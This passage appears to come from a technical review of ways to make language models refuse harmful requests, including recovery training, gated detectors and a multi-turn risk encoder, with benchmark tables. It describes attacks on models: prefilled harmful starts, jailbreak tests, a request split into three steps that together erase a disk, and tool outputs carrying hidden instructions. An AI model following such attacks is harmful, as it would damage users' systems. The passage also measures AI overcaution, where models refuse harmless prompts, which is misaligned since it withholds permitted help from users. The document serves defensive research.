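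To make refusals deeper, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training answer began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. They also included harmless instructions paired with the original model's own answers. After this training, the attack succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time with five supplied tokens and 4.5 per cent with 40. The GSM8K score barely changed, from 25.5 to 25.2, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5.

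Training a model to refuse even after a harmful start needn't change the refusals it already gives, which weakens this objection. If the original model makes a harmful start once in 1,000 responses to a prompt, a policy that differs only after such starts is within 0.001 of the original in total variation on that prompt. A token gate is designed to change only what follows such starts, and SafeRI's adapter is trained on similar examples. Whether this helps when the harmful start is supplied to the model depends on whether the risk head recognises it.

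### Training a model to recover from its own mistakes

Qi and colleagues used harmful beginnings that another model had written, while *Self-ReSET* collects them from the reasoning model being trained. During reinforcement learning, a separate guard model labels each token of the reasoning safe or unsafe. After two unsafe labels in a row, the software cuts the text at the first unsafe token and stores that beginning with the prompt. Later attempts start from these beginnings. A safe answer gets a reward of 1 unless it refuses a harmless prompt.

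The training set has 1,500 prompts of each kind. In the table, plain reinforcement learning uses the same algorithm without the stored mistakes. The WildJailbreak and Fortress scores are the percentage of attacks the model resisted. Higher is better for every score in the table.

| Model | Version | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
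| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Original | 48.1 | 49.6 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 51.9 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 66.4 | 95.2 | 91.2 | 50.2 |
| | Recovery training | 91.3 | 82.4 | 96.4 | 91.1 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Original | 48.8 | 48.0 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 44.4 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 46.5 |
| | Recovery training | 94.6 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 87.3 | 47.1 |
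| Qwen3-8B | Original | 56.0 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 91.6 | 60.0 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 62.7 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 60.0 |
| | Recovery training | 95.1 | 77.2 | 96.4 | 91.8 | 62.3 |

This always-on method improved safety substantially without lowering the mathematics averages. Only Qwen3-8B became more likely to refuse harmless XSTest prompts, by the equivalent of six prompts out of 250. However, the harmless training prompts were all direct questions, and XSTest also consists of short questions. These results don't cover harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, where Fu and colleagues found the largest rise in refusals.

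The original models resisted only about half of the attacks in the two jailbreak tests, so there was much to gain by changing them. The same small rise in refusals would be harder to justify for a model that already resisted 99 per cent of attacks.

### Harm spread over several steps

A token gate can miss failures in which no single turn is unsafe. For example, an agent that can run commands might receive three requests: write a function that returns a deletion command, write another that returns the name of the top-level folder, and combine the two results and run them as a command. Neither function does damage on its own, and the last request doesn't mention deletion. The combined command would erase the disk, but this is clear only from the whole conversation.

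Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, keep the model that chooses the actions frozen and give it a summary of the danger so far. Before each action:

1. A safety encoder, which is the same model with a small LoRA adapter switched on, reads the whole history.
2. It turns the history into eight vectors.
3. The software switches the adapter off, adds the vectors to the frozen model's input, and lets that model write the next action.

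To train the encoder, they show the original model each harmful task in one piece, so its purpose is plain, and keep the valid refusals. The encoder then learns to make the model refuse in the same way when the task is spread over several turns. In a smaller test of 30 tasks, no attacks succeeded when the encoder was trained on the model's own refusals, but 36.7 per cent succeeded when it was trained on refusals from the larger Kimi-K2.5. This supports Lee and colleagues' preference for a model's own answers, in this case with a frozen backbone.

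The training loss is

L = L_safe + 3 · KL(with vectors ‖ original),

where the KL term is an average over the tokens of 20 stored harmless examples. L_safe covers 36 harmful ones. If the original model already stops safely, Dai and colleagues leave the example out of L_safe. That avoids teaching it a new refusal, but it doesn't preserve the old one, because the encoder acts before every action and the KL term covers only harmless tasks. The weights are frozen and the policy is still always-on.

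On 295 tasks with eight kinds of tools absent from the training, attack success fell from 59.0 to 6.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, from 41.0 to zero for Ministral-3-8B and from 63.4 to 6.8 for Gemma-4-E4B.

Harmless behaviour held up well on the reported measures. There were no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, although the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. AgentDojo tests agents whose tools return text containing hidden malicious instructions. On that test, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 83.5 to 88.7 per cent for Qwen, but fell from 56.7 to 54.5 per cent for Ministral and from 27.8 to 26.7 per cent for Gemma. Qwen's five-point gain is welcome, but it also means the encoder changed what the agent did on harmless tasks. Protection was much weaker on AgentDojo, where attack success on Qwen fell only from 20.7 to 13.1 per cent.

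A system with a frozen backbone can therefore detect harm across several steps, provided that some component reads the whole history. Dai and colleagues could add a gate that withholds the vectors when the history looks harmless, which would restore the original policy exactly on those tasks. But the gate would have to recognise evidence scattered across the history by itself.

### When the detector misses

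A closed gate leaves the original policy in place, whether the response is harmless or the detector has missed a danger. When the detector misses a danger, the response is as likely to be harmful as it would be without the gate. An always-on change still acts on that response and may make it safer. This is probably why SafeRI's adapter gained more on MSSBench when it was always on.

Let u be the share of responses that the original model gets wrong, d the share of these that the detector catches in time, and f the share of caught responses that the correction fixes. The gate leaves a share u(1 − df) of all responses unsafe. Even if the correction fixes every caught response (f = 1), u(1 − d) remain unsafe.

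An estimate of d from ordinary test data may be too optimistic. Many detectors read the hidden states of the model they protect. If the model fails because it doesn't represent a request as dangerous, a detector that relies on the same states is likely to miss the request too. A developer should therefore measure d on the original model's own failures, not on harmful text in general.

Training can correct some disguised failures. *Self-ReSET* includes a test in which the attacker supplies reasoning that gradually plays down a harmful request. Before recovery training, the two DeepSeek models never recovered. Afterwards, one recovered 23.5 per cent of the time and the other 37 per cent, so most attacks still succeeded.

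Always-on training also has weaknesses. *TRACE* (2026), which studies multi-turn conversations, points out that preference training can widen the gap between a safe and an unsafe response by suppressing a single token. Later unsafe tokens may remain as likely as before, as in the refusals that Qi and colleagues studied. The paper bounds the risk over a conversation only under assumptions about how many of the dangerous cases the training covers, and new risk elsewhere can cancel the gain.

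### Choosing what to preserve

The choice depends mostly on how often the original model fails. Suppose that a gate fixes 60 per cent of failures and worsens 0.2 per cent of safe answers, while always-on training fixes 90 per cent and worsens 2 per cent. For every 10,000 answers:

| Unsafe under the original policy | Extra failures that always-on training fixes | Extra safe answers that it worsens |
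|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 179 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 144 |

In the first row, always-on training worsens about twelve safe answers for each extra failure it fixes. A gate is the reasonable choice there if the failures are mild, such as a rude joke. If they could help someone build a weapon, making twelve answers slightly worse to fix one failure may be acceptable. In the second row, the original model is too unsafe for preserving its safe answers to be the main concern, and a developer should retrain it.

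Retraining is also reasonable when the detector misses the failures that matter most, or when the developer wants different safe answers, as OpenAI did. In the second case, some of the changes in the last column are improvements, and a penalty for departing from the original policy should apply only to the answers worth keeping. Those may include bare refusals on the most dangerous subjects.

A developer can also use both methods, first training the model until its ordinary answers and refusals are good, then freezing it and adding a gate for the remaining failures. The developer should build the gate's detector after this training, because a threshold set on the old model's hidden states may not work on the new one.
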